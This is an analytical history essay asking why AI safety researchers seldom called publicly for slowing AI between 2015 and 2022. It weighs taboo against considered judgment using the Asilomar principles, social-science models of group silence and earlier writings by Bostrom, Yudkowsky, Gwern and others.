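# Taboo or considered judgment: why AI safety researchers rarely called for slowing AI, 2015–2022

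## What was left unsaid, by whom and when

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and writers who work on catastrophic risk from advanced artificial intelligence. Between 2015 and 2022, many of its members came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, or through LessWrong, a web forum about clear reasoning. Many believed that AI systems more capable than people could cause human extinction, yet hardly any argued publicly that companies should build such systems more slowly or that governments should make them do so. In 2022 some members began to ask why. Some thought the subject had been close to taboo, while others thought that people had considered it and had good reasons not to pursue it.

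### The community and the companies

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded under an earlier name, worked on the theory of alignment, or how to make a very capable AI system do what its makers intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Tallinn also helped start the Future of Life Institute in 2014, and two of its conferences produced the community's best-known public statements of the period. Much of the everyday argument took place on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and Scott Alexander's blog, which was first called Slate Star Codex and later Astral Codex Ten.

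In August 2022, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* that many people in AI safety believed that unaligned AI could end the world, that nobody yet knew how to align it, and that the best chance lay in delaying superintelligence (AI far more able than any human) until somebody did. He also cited the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk of extinction from AI at about 10 per cent, compared with 0.0001 per cent per century for an asteroid impact. Many in the community therefore already wanted delay, but few of them campaigned for it.

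Alexander thought AI safety worked much as if Exxon and Greenpeace were two wings of one "fossil fuel community" whose members all went to the same parties. Two of the largest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two largest companies advancing AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence and was an early proponent of safety work. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and helped create OpenAI the same year, according to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018). Safety researchers who left OpenAI later founded Anthropic, which raised $580 million. Alexander wrote that most of this money came from rationalists (the circle around LessWrong) and effective altruists.

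Safety researchers also built AI systems, as a researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021 recounts in *What just happened?*, a retrospective essay. Dario Amodei, lead author of an early paper on safety problems, led the effort to scale up OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and in 2020 helped to start work on DeepMind's first large language model. The essay is one insider's remorseful account, so its judgements of motive need to be read with care. But the careers alone show that a campaign against the companies would have been awkward, because many people in the safety community would have had to oppose friends, employers or people they had funded.

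### What counts as slowing AI

The most useful definition of slowing AI came at the end of the period, from Katja Grace, a researcher at the AI Impacts project. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) counts three kinds of change. AI progress in general can slow, as it would if funding declined. Researchers and funders can shift effort from the work that leads most directly to danger towards safer work, for instance if they grow worried about very large models. Researchers can also halt a category of work until they are highly confident it is safe, which for some systems might mean never resuming it. Grace included safety measures that cause delay only as a side effect.

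Most of the methods she suggested were undramatic. People could persuade funders and hardware manufacturers to stop pushing AI forward, restrict the supply of computing power, change how journals release results, or get laboratories to agree in advance on the conditions for stopping. Slowdown advocacy means arguing openly for slowing AI progress now by any such lawful means, from funding choices to regulation.

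A pause is a narrower measure, a temporary halt to developing the most capable AI systems. The best-known call for one is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for at least six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4. Such a pause can end on a set date, whereas the halts in Grace's definition end when researchers are confident that the work is safe. A person can support slowing progress through funding or regulation and still think a pause is a bad idea.

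### Acceptable positions and the missing one

Grace acknowledged that the community had considered the speed of AI, writing that "Don't actively speed up AI progress" was a popular position. At its strongest, this norm extended to safety research itself, and a critic complained in *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* that people had become afraid to publish even alignment work. But not everyone followed the norm. *What just happened?* describes safety researchers who defended rapid progress because it would use up the easy gains early and leave less room for a sudden jump later.

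Differential technological development was also acceptable. It means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, rather than slowing technology in general. In practice it overlaps with Grace's shift of effort towards safer work, so part of what she called slowing was already being discussed under another name.

People could also discuss coordination that would happen later. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that as superintelligence came closer the best course might be to pause and analyse the systems in minute detail, as Alexander quoted in his Astral Codex Ten essay. Bostrom made a similar argument in remarks transcribed by the Trustless Computing Association. He called the speed of AI progress "a fairly hard variable to change very much", because large forces were pushing on it, and thought it more promising to ensure that whoever got there first had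 enough of a lead to go slowly for a few months during the transition. If the transcript is accurate, Bostrom had considered slowing and had a reason for postponing it. Such a plan also requires nothing of the companies until superintelligence is close.

Grace found a lack of active work to slow AI now, and of willingness to pursue that aim under its own name. She suspected that people winced at the phrase "slow down AI" and considered only those ways of slowing AI that went by another name, though she added that this might be unfair. Searching for the phrase will therefore miss some of the thinking about slowing AI, while a broad definition will count documents as slowdown advocacy even if their signatories never proposed a slowdown.

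### What the community asked for in public

The Future of Life Institute held the first of its two conferences, a private meeting, in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The institute and Tallinn paid for it, as CSER's director Ó hÉigeartaigh recorded in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). An open letter followed, and by 11 January more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015).

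The Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is short and mild. The signatories recommended "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". They called the potential benefits huge, thought eradicating disease and poverty was conceivable, and wanted to avoid "potential pitfalls". They accepted making AI more capable as one purpose of research and asked for work on its benefit to society as well. The letter does not use the words "risk", "extinction" or "superintelligence", or suggest that the field should move more slowly.

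The range of signatories helps explain the tone. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Grace signed, and so did all three founders of DeepMind, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Yudkowsky later cited that laboratory as one whose leaders openly disdained talk of safety. Because people with such different views could all endorse the statement, it is weak evidence of what the most worried among them wanted. It is better evidence that they chose to use their public voice to build a broad coalition for research.

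The second conference met at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Amodei and Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Musk sat on a nine-person panel about superintelligence. Participants drew up 23 principles for the development of AI. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers surveyed participants beforehand, revised their draft, put it to small groups for criticism, and kept only the principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported.

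Some headings in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) suggest slowing AI more strongly than the text beneath them does. Under "Race Avoidance", participants agreed that teams should cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", which limits how developers may compete but sets no limit on pace. "Capability Caution" is about forecasting, and warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. The principle closest to a restriction covers systems that improve or copy themselves, which participants wanted to place under "strict safety and control measures". That would permit such systems under supervision, whereas Grace's third kind of slowing would halt work on them until it was possible to be confident in their safety. Another principle says that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, but doesn't say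 when. Participants opposed a race outright only on weapons, agreeing that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should not happen. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reports that the institute had already produced an open letter on that subject after Puerto Rico.

The principles go further than the letter of two years before, because they name "catastrophic or existential risks" and call for mitigation in proportion to them. Some signatories were still uneasy. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted the principle about not assuming upper limits on AI's capabilities but told the Future of Life Institute that it bothered him, because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger and so distracted from nearer problems such as job loss. With a 90 per cent threshold for adoption, a proposal to slow the field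 could have failed even if most participants supported it. The published account gives no sign that anyone made one.

Alexander, who attended Asilomar, reported a talk about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety research in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). The speaker mentioned a postdoctoral researcher who had pursued an interest in safety secretly, for fear of his professor, and later learned that the professor was doing the same. Alexander thought the organisers had made attendance respectable by surrounding an afternoon on superintelligence with sessions on unemployment and autonomous weapons. If some AI researchers in 2017 felt they had to hide an interest in studying safety, a call to slow their whole field probably lay far outside their Overton window, the range of policies that a person can propose at a given time without others dismissing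 them as extreme. Such a call may still have been acceptable on LessWrong or in a seminar room at Oxford, where people had discussed extinction openly for years.

### Two interpretations

On the taboo interpretation, people avoided the subject without having examined it, because raising it would hurt them socially or felt improper. The best evidence for this is that the same people who thought it worth trying to design a safe superintelligence, perhaps the hardest technical task anyone has attempted, dismissed coordination to delay one as hopelessly difficult. In Grace's experience, people's usual first answer to the idea of slowing AI was "of course not", after which they avoided thinking about it further. She agreed with the LessWrong writer lc that there had been a "quasi-taboo". The ties with the companies are an obvious source of pressure, since people would avoid the topic without being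 told to if they could all see that raising it would sound like an attack on friends.

Under the considered-judgment interpretation, people had weighed slowdown advocacy and rejected it for reasons they could state. Alexander laid out such reasons in his Astral Codex Ten essay. A campaign to shame AI companies would most harm those that could be shamed, which at the time were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and would hand the lead to developers who cared less about safety. He asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, using dates he admitted were made up. The community might also lose its safety teams inside the companies, its access to the latest models and the goodwill of the young AI researchers it hoped to recruit. Someone who accepted this argument would have kept quiet for tactical reasons, even without a taboo.

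Both interpretations may be true of different people. A strategist might have worked through the argument about AI races in 2015, while a student who arrived in 2019 might have accepted the conclusion without examining the argument. One person could also have had sound reasons for not calling for a slowdown and been glad of them because they made an uncomfortable subject easy to drop.

"Silence" here means a lack of public advocacy, and private talk may have been quite different. Grace warned that she had only "a one-person window" into a large community and that conversations in Washington, or elsewhere in Berkeley, might have been different. The Asilomar organisers discouraged participants from reporting who had said what. Alexander knew of a team that was trying to get the companies to agree on a common policy for publishing dangerous results, and when he asked specialists in AI policy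 what the plan was, some replied that perhaps it was a secret. The public silence was not complete by August 2022, when Alexander wrote that the question he received most often about AI safety was why there was no campaign against the companies, and that people in the movement often asked it too.

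## How groups fall silent, and what each interpretation predicts

A group can stay silent about a proposal that most of its members privately favour, or about one they have examined and rejected. Social scientists have studied for decades how people in groups come to hide what they want, and in 2013 three Oxford researchers gave a reason for holding back even from an action one believes to be right. Public silence fits either account, so explaining the AI safety community's silence requires knowing what else each account predicts about old documents, private opinion, the treatment of people who spoke up, and the way the silence ended.

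### Misjudging what others think

Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most members of a group privately doubt a norm but each believes the others accept it. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) reviews the evidence from student drinking, where psychologists have studied it closely. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found in 1993 that students rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than their friends and the average student, though students as a whole can't be less comfortable than average. H. Wesley Perkins and Alan Berkowitz had earlier asked students which of five statements described their own attitude and which described the general attitude on campus. Almost two thirds chose a moderate statement for themselves, and fewer than 20 per cent chose either of two more permissive ones, yet over 60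 per cent thought one of those permissive statements described the campus. Students knew their own misgivings but saw only how other people behaved.

Schroeder and Prentice tested whether correcting the mistake would change behaviour. They randomly assigned 452 first-year Princeton students to one of two kinds of discussion soon after they arrived. In one, students saw data on how people misjudge their peers and talked about the social pressures around drinking. In the other, they discussed how to make responsible decisions. Four to six months later, students who had learned about the misperception reported drinking significantly less. The evidence is limited because the researchers followed up only some of the students and relied on self-reports, but it suggests that people can change what they do after learning only what their peers think. If members of the AI safety community misjudged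 each other in a similar way, a survey of their opinions could have led them to speak more openly, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

Miller (2023) adds that pluralistic ignorance requires the members of a group to share the misperception. One researcher who wrongly thought his colleagues would scorn a call for slower AI would not be enough, because most of those colleagues would have had to make the same mistake about one another. The misperception can also become accurate over time. Prentice and Miller found that male students gradually moved their private attitudes towards what they wrongly took to be the average. Similarly, a researcher who kept quiet about his doubts in 2016 might have stopped having them by 2020, and a survey taken then would have recorded sincere agreement.

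In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, who directed a polling institute in West Germany, explained how such a mistake could grow. She argued that people fear isolation and so watch which opinions are gaining ground. Those who think their side is winning speak up, and those who think it is losing go quiet. Others who share the losing view then hear it less often, think it has less support than it does, and become quieter too.

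She tested this with surveys of between 1,000 and 2,000 people each, mostly in 1971 and 1972. Interviewers asked respondents to imagine a long train journey and say whether they would join other passengers in talking about a controversial subject. In August 1972 she compared two groups that both expected socialism to establish itself in West Germany. Of the 229 people who welcomed the prospect, 53 per cent said they would discuss it, compared with only 28 per cent of the larger group, the 388 who thought it a danger. Interest in politics didn't account for the gap, which appeared both among people who followed politics (67 against 43 per cent) and among those who did not (34 against 16 per cent).

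Noelle-Neumann thought that the direction people expected opinion to move mattered more than its current balance. In January 1971, supporters and opponents of recognising East Germany each tended to believe their own side was in the majority. But 70 per cent of the supporters expected their side to grow over the next year, compared with 29 per cent of the opponents. An AI safety researcher who saw money and talent pouring into larger models might likewise have concluded that support for slowing down would shrink.

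The evidence for the spiral of silence is weaker than the theory's fame suggests. Noelle-Neumann's respondents were describing an imaginary conversation, and when Fuchs and colleagues (1991) ran their own survey, they found no relation between people's readiness to speak in public and whether they thought the majority agreed with them. Noelle-Neumann herself found that opponents of West Germany's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw and supporters of the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss were at least as willing to talk as the majority, though both groups were clear minorities. She suggested that a long struggle can reduce a losing side to a hard core who have grown used to isolation. This complicates applying the theory to AI safety, because people who had spent years telling sceptical strangers that AI might kill everyone had already put up with a good deal of isolation. If fear kept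 them quiet about slowing AI, it was probably fear of one another's disapproval more than the public's.

### Hidden preferences and thresholds

Preference falsification means publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private one, under social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran used it to explain why revolutions surprise people. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. He then has each person choose a public position by weighing reputation against integrity:

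V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

In this equation, x is the private preference, y is the one the person expresses, and V is what the person gains by expressing it. R is the reputational benefit, which grows as more people, and more influential people, publicly take the same side. Kuran included camaraderie, social support and a sense of importance in R, as well as fear of punishment. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greatest when y equals x. People in the model ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is so small.

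As a result, a large body of opinion can remain hidden. In one of Kuran's examples, 20 per cent of the population want complete change, yet nobody says so, because anyone who did would stand alone. If people came to believe that just over 15 per cent would openly support the opposition, supporters would begin to declare themselves and the rest would follow until support was unanimous. Kuran also found that a shift in private opinion can prepare the way for such a change, but it takes a change in the rewards for speaking, or in how many others people expect to speak, to set it off. He points out that a CIA study found the Shah of Iran very secure in September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran later explained the East European revolutions of 1989 in the same way. He argued that people who hid their hostility to their governments had misled even themselves about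 the chances of a successful uprising.

Two of Kuran's assumptions fit the AI safety community badly. He treats each person's influence as negligible, but the community was small, and someone as well known as Bostrom could expect a public call for slowing AI to have consequences. He also assumes, for simplicity, that everyone openly backs one side or the other, but an AI safety researcher could talk about alignment and never mention the pace of AI. If the researcher wanted a slowdown and kept quiet because of the expected reaction, that would be self-censorship, which compromises a person's integrity less than praising a government they hate. Someone who signed the 2015 letter about AI's huge potential benefits might have believed all of it and still wanted AI to come more slowly.

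In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) showed how little it can take to decide whether people speak. He defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. Suppose that seven researchers all privately favour slowing AI. One will say so publicly once one other person has, another once two others have, and so on up to a researcher who waits for seven. All seven keep quiet, because nobody will go first. But if an outsider speaks, the researcher who needed one other speaker joins in. That makes two speakers, which is enough for the next researcher, and this continues until all seven have spoken.

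Now suppose the researcher who was waiting for one other person to speak waits for two instead. The average threshold rises only from 4 to about 4.1, and all seven still favour slowing AI. But when the outsider speaks, nobody follows, and it would take two outsiders to get all seven to speak.

Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. They all riot, but if the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, one person would break a window and the other 99 would look on. His general rule is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the proportion who have joined by time t and F(x) is the proportion whose threshold is x or lower. People stop joining when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has already acted. Granovetter warns that it is therefore risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does.

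The same warning applies to a group that suddenly starts talking. A threshold is the point at which a person thinks the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks, and people with the same threshold may have different reasons for it. One researcher might wait for five others because she fears for her job. Another might wait for five because he has concluded that a lone call would make the idea look cranky, while a call from six people would not. Both would speak at the same moment. A rush of people speaking out is therefore what one would expect whether they had kept quiet out of fear or for tactical reasons.

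### Enforcing a norm one doubts

If pressure kept people quiet, somebody had to apply it, or at least seem likely to. In a project summary for NIAS, the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study, the sociologist Michael Macy used Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes to show why this is puzzling. People go along with the pretence because they fear criticism, but it is harder to see why someone who can't see the clothes would criticise anyone else for admitting the same. According to a hypothesis in a related project summary, reproduced in the database Grantome, people enforce norms they privately question to make their own compliance look sincere.

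*The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) explored the problem with a computer simulation. A few fanatics support a norm, the vast majority oppose it, and each simulated person decides whether to comply with it and whether to enforce it. Support for the norm never snowballed when everyone was connected to everyone else, but when people could see only their immediate neighbours, the norm could take hold in one place and then spread. A simulation like this can show only that an unpopular norm can spread this way.

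The AI safety community resembled both of these networks. Anyone could read what anyone else posted on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, but new employees at DeepMind or OpenAI would mostly have judged what was acceptable from the people around them. If a norm that few people believed in kept the community from discussing a slowdown, that norm should have been stronger in offices than on the forums. Some of the people who discouraged talk of slowing AI should also have favoured slowing it themselves.

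### Restraint with reasons

Someone can also favour an action, be able to take it, and still have good reason not to. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can take an action that will significantly affect the rest. If each relies on their own judgment about whether to act, the group will act more often than it should.

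Suppose that a public campaign against the AI companies would do more harm than good, and that ten well-meaning people could each start one. Each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 per cent. With n people and an error rate of p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. The most optimistic person effectively decides for everyone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this with the "winner's curse" at an auction, where the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

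As a remedy, Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone. An Effective Altruism Forum entry that Schubert (2022) edited lists several ways to practice such restraint. Members of a group can adopt a procedure for deciding together, discuss the matter before anyone acts, or make it a norm to defer to what the others believe or do.

Someone who followed this advice would be hard to tell apart from someone who was afraid. He might privately favour a campaign for slower AI, notice that nobody he respected was running one, and infer that they knew of a drawback he had missed. He might also ask an outspoken colleague to stop, because one loud campaigner could lose everyone the companies' goodwill. He would then be keeping quiet about his own preference and discouraging others from speaking, much as in the simulation by Centola and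 colleagues.

This reasoning was available throughout the period. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* began as a working paper from Bostrom's institute and appeared in a journal in January 2016. It is plausible that some people applied the reasoning to slowing AI, though its availability does not prove that they did.

The unilateralist's curse also applies only to harm that a lone campaigner could do by speaking, such as making the companies hostile to everyone who worked on safety. It gives no reason to think that a slowdown would happen too readily, because one campaigner can't slow AI the way one scientist can leak the design of a weapon. A slowdown would take the agreement of funders, companies or governments. The principle of conformity is itself open to dispute. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom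 and his co-authors conceded that the historical record does not support the principle.

Deferring to a group also works only if one knows what its members think. If each person takes the others' silence as their verdict, everyone may be deferring to people who are also deferring, and restraint that began with a good argument can end as pluralistic ignorance. Discussion would prevent this, and would usually leave traces in emails, meeting notes or drafts, though these might not be public. Some people may have thought that talk of AI's power was an information hazard (true information whose spread could cause harm) because it might draw more money into the race. They would have had reason to keep their deliberations off the forums, so a historian would have to look in private papers.

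### Other routes to the same silence

Perhaps slowing AI never occurred to many people. A norm can cause this if it lasts long enough. The website Living Economics notes in a summary of Kuran's ideas that someone who has never heard that women should have the same education as men may well not think of it. A newcomer to AI safety in 2019 who had never heard anyone propose slowing AI could have been in a similar position. But this can't explain the silence of the community's leading figures. Hassabis and Bostrom had both talked about slowing down when superintelligence was close, so doing it sooner was at most a small extension of an idea they already had.

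Shared premises could also have kept people from ever considering whether to call for a slowdown. A student who took for granted Bostrom's view that the speed of AI progress is hard to change would have chosen a career by comparing kinds of alignment research with each other, but not with campaigning. He would have had no hidden opinion that he was afraid to voice. This differs from considered judgment only in that he had not examined the premise himself. Dozens of people could have started from a conclusion that Bostrom had reached by reasoning.

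Self-interest and friendship may have discouraged people more directly from calling for a slowdown. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to be slower to strike than those with it, and safety researchers whose salaries came from AI companies had similar cause for caution. Such a researcher could have known that his colleagues agreed with him and still have preferred not to campaign against a friend's employer. If these ties mattered, people without them should have spoken earlier and more bluntly. However, considered judgment could produce the same pattern, because the people inside the companies were also the ones with access to protect, and they may have sincerely thought that access was worth more than a campaign.

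### What to look for

Most single findings fit more than one of these explanations. If an anonymous survey found strong support for slowing AI, that would fit a taboo, but it would also fit restraint by people who favoured a slowdown and deferred to the group. It would help more to know whether respondents underestimated how many colleagues agreed with them, and whether they wrote down their reasons for staying silent at the time. Reasons that first appear after the silence ended carry less weight, because people can misremember whether an argument or discomfort kept them quiet.

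Reactions to dissenters also help distinguish the two interpretations. People who have rejected a proposal on its merits can be expected to explain what is wrong with it, whereas people protecting a taboo will object that someone raised it at all. Members of the community argued in April 2022 over the word "taboo", which implies the second kind of reaction.

The timing of a change in what people say is hard to interpret. A startling new AI system might persuade people that the danger was nearer than they had thought, and it might also make the danger more respectable to discuss. If many people called for a slowdown soon afterwards, it would still be unclear whether they had changed their minds or only expected others to react differently.

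| Explanation | Written records from the time | Private opinion | Reactions to dissenters | Speed and cause of later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Few arguments for or against slowing AI; euphemisms for it | More support than people voice; members underestimate how many agree | Objections to raising the subject, some from people who privately agree | Sudden, once a few people speak or a survey reveals what others think |
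| Considered judgment | Specific arguments against slowdown advocacy, perhaps only in private papers | Opposition to campaigning, with reasons, even among some who would welcome slower AI | Counter-arguments, and requests to consult others before acting | Follows evidence that bears on the stated reasons; fast or slow depending on that evidence |
| Never thought of | No mention, even in private | No settled view | Surprise and curiosity | Quick, once someone proposes it |
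| Shared premises | Frequent statements of the premise; little about slowing AI itself | Doubt that slowing AI is possible, with little thought about whether it is desirable | Dismissal as unrealistic, without much hostility | Many people change their minds together when the premise fails |
| Interest and friendship | Less candour from people with ties to AI companies | Similar support among people with and without ties, but less willingness to voice it among those with them | Coolness from colleagues; warnings about jobs or funding | Uneven; follows changes of job, funding or friendship |

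## What was published about slowing AI before 2022

Reasons people wrote down before 2022 are better evidence of what they thought at the time than reasons they gave afterwards. Several writers in or near the AI safety community discussed slowing, restricting or banning AI, some of them in the 2000s. Most considered it impractical, and a few doubted that it would make anyone safer. The fullest discussions mostly appeared before 2015, and many later ones were only passages in books or forum replies.

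### Early arguments, 2002–2013

The idea of differential technological development included slowing from the start. An Effective Altruism Forum text, *Differential technological development*, quotes a 2002 paper in which Bostrom recommended "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" while speeding up beneficial ones. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defensive systems in place before many independent powers had offensive ones, because a widely shared technology is extremely hard to contain.

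In a chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies by how many people had to cooperate. A local strategy needs only one capable, well-funded group, a majoritarian strategy needs most people to cooperate, and a unanimous strategy fails if even a small group refuses. He wrote that speeding up a useful technology is local, but slowing a dangerous one is majoritarian and difficult, and halting one tends to require unanimity, which he considered impossible. He thought raising a hundred million dollars would be hard, but vastly easier than changing politics worldwide. He granted that movements sometimes win after decades of work, but warned that history books mostly leave out those that failed.

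Yudkowsky also expected that the first AI to cross some threshold of ability, such as being able to improve itself, would determine what happened to everyone. In that case, even an agreement among a majority would not be enough, because one group outside it could build the dangerous system. He did not think later was always better, because he wanted safe AI to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. He thought safe AI would help people control nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would probably make AI easier to build without making it safer.

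Unusually, Yudkowsky also explained what would change his plans. If AI did not improve in sudden jumps, he thought it might be enough for most developers to build safe systems, and laws could help by requiring researchers to report their safety strategies or by penalising those whose AI caused damage. His remarks on slowing technology take up only a few sentences, though they draw on several pages about strategy. He dated the draft 31 August 2006, before DeepMind or OpenAI existed.

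Carl Shulman, who worked at the same institute, was more willing to treat restriction as an open question. Shulman (2011) asked whether international agreements like those on nuclear weapons could regulate an AI arms race, and what the obstacles were. He argued that giving AI systems more computing power would speed up progress but also make them too fast or too numerous for people to supervise closely. Countries might accept obvious risks to gain an advantage, and those with the lowest estimates of the danger would be more likely to take the lead. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the overconfident party builds AI instead of campaigning against it.

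The most detailed study of how to slow a technology was *Slowing Moore's Law*, by the essayist Gwern. It argued that governments could hold back Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper and more powerful computing, by regulating the factories that make advanced processors. Gwern was working on the essay by 2012 and cited a similar informal proposal that a writer named Berglas had made from 2009. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing, and a new factory cost billions of dollars. He cited a count of 20 manufacturers making an older generation of chips but only five making a much newer one. He expected regulation to work even if manufacturers built smaller plants to escape it, because small plants would be so inefficient that prices would rise and progress would slow anyway.

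Gwern also questioned the evidence that progress in computing could not be stopped. Moore's law had held for 60 years, but governments had subsidised it and nobody had seriously tried to slow it. If it had survived a legal attack, as file-sharing had, he would have counted that as evidence that it was robust. He pointed out that Ming China gave up its great sea voyages and Tokugawa Japan suppressed firearms.

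Even so, Gwern was not calling for slower AI. He thought regulation could delay brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software. Emulation needs enormous computing power, whereas an AI designed from scratch might need much less, so expensive chips would make it more likely that the designed AI came first. He declined to argue that this was desirable, because slower economic growth leads to deaths and the case for accepting them would have to be very strong. Still, the subject was not off limits, and the summary he posted on LessWrong drew 89 comments.

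*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala, 2013), which MIRI published in July 2013, was the first broad review of what people had suggested doing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI able to do most of what human minds can. Kaj Sotala had been a researcher at MIRI, and his co-author Roman Yampolskiy was at the University of Louisville. The report had 60 pages and more than 250 references, and a journal version (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014) followed on 19 December 2014. Their list of social responses ranged from doing nothing to regulating the technology to giving it up altogether, which they called relinquishment.

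"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk", a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, treated relinquishment, or giving up the development of AGI, as a serious proposal dating back to Samuel Butler's warnings about machines in 1863. Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed both outlawing AGI and restricting hardware, but rejected relinquishment. They argued that it had the weaknesses of regulation to a greater degree, and they knew of no general-purpose technology that people had successfully given up for good. This was a considered judgment, because they reviewed the proposal and gave reasons for rejecting it. But a ten-year delay doesn't require a precedent for giving up a technology permanently, so their verdict counts less against slowing AI than against abandoning it.

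Three months later, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modeled the assumption that developers would race each other mathematically. In the model, each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team gains 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and nothing if there is a disaster. The number e is the enmity between the teams, or how much they mind losing to each other.

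Suppose there are two teams, each knows what the other can do, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then gain almost s − Δ on average, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leading team with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 can raise its safety to 0.4 without tempting its rival to overtake, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If enmity rises to 1, the leader can raise its safety only to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Additional teams can also increase the danger, as can teams knowing more about one another's progress.

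The model supports Bostrom's hope for a leading developer far enough ahead to slow down near the end. But it assumes that teams choose their precautions separately and cannot make a binding promise to slow down together, so it provides little evidence about whether an agreement could work and does not prove that racing was inevitable.

*International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Tomasik 2013) came closer to recommending action. Brian Tomasik, of the Foundational Research Institute, thought that governments had a decent chance of building AGI first and that hostility between them would lead to more risk-taking and worse judgment. He therefore suggested that donors consider international cooperation when they compared charities. His section on ways to avoid an arms race takes up about a page, and in the next he asks whether such efforts are cost-effective.

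Tomasik also warned against publicising the idea of an arms race too openly, in case doing so accelerated one. Concern about information hazards was therefore a stated reason for discretion before 2015, and someone who wanted less racing could conclude that they should talk about it less. The Center on Long-Term Risk's copy, which Tomasik last updated in February 2016, still includes the warning.

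### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) covered the question of speed most fully, in a chapter on strategy. The chapter includes the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Someone who accepts this will expect superintelligence at some point, but the conjecture doesn't specify when it will arrive or what people will have invented by then.

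Bostrom considered the objection that cutting funding for a dangerous field is futile because researchers elsewhere will do the work anyway. He observed that scientists rarely make the same objection when a government offers to increase their funding. If more funding speeds up a field, cuts should slow it down. Eight years later, Grace complained of a similar double standard about coordination.

He argued that whether a slower pace would be safer depended on the kind of risk. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike or nuclear war, grows with the time people spend in a vulnerable condition. A step risk comes from making a transition, and it depends more on how well people have prepared than on how long the transition takes. Superintelligence is mainly a step risk, so more time to prepare would help. But superintelligence might also end some state risks, and every year of waiting leaves people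 exposed to those.

He leaned towards slower progress in hardware, because plentiful computing power would bring superintelligence sooner, let people build it with less understanding, and make a sudden jump in ability more likely. But he doubted that people worried about AI could do much to slow that progress. He also acknowledged that people alive today have a selfish reason to prefer speed, because a superintelligence might cure the diseases that will otherwise kill them.

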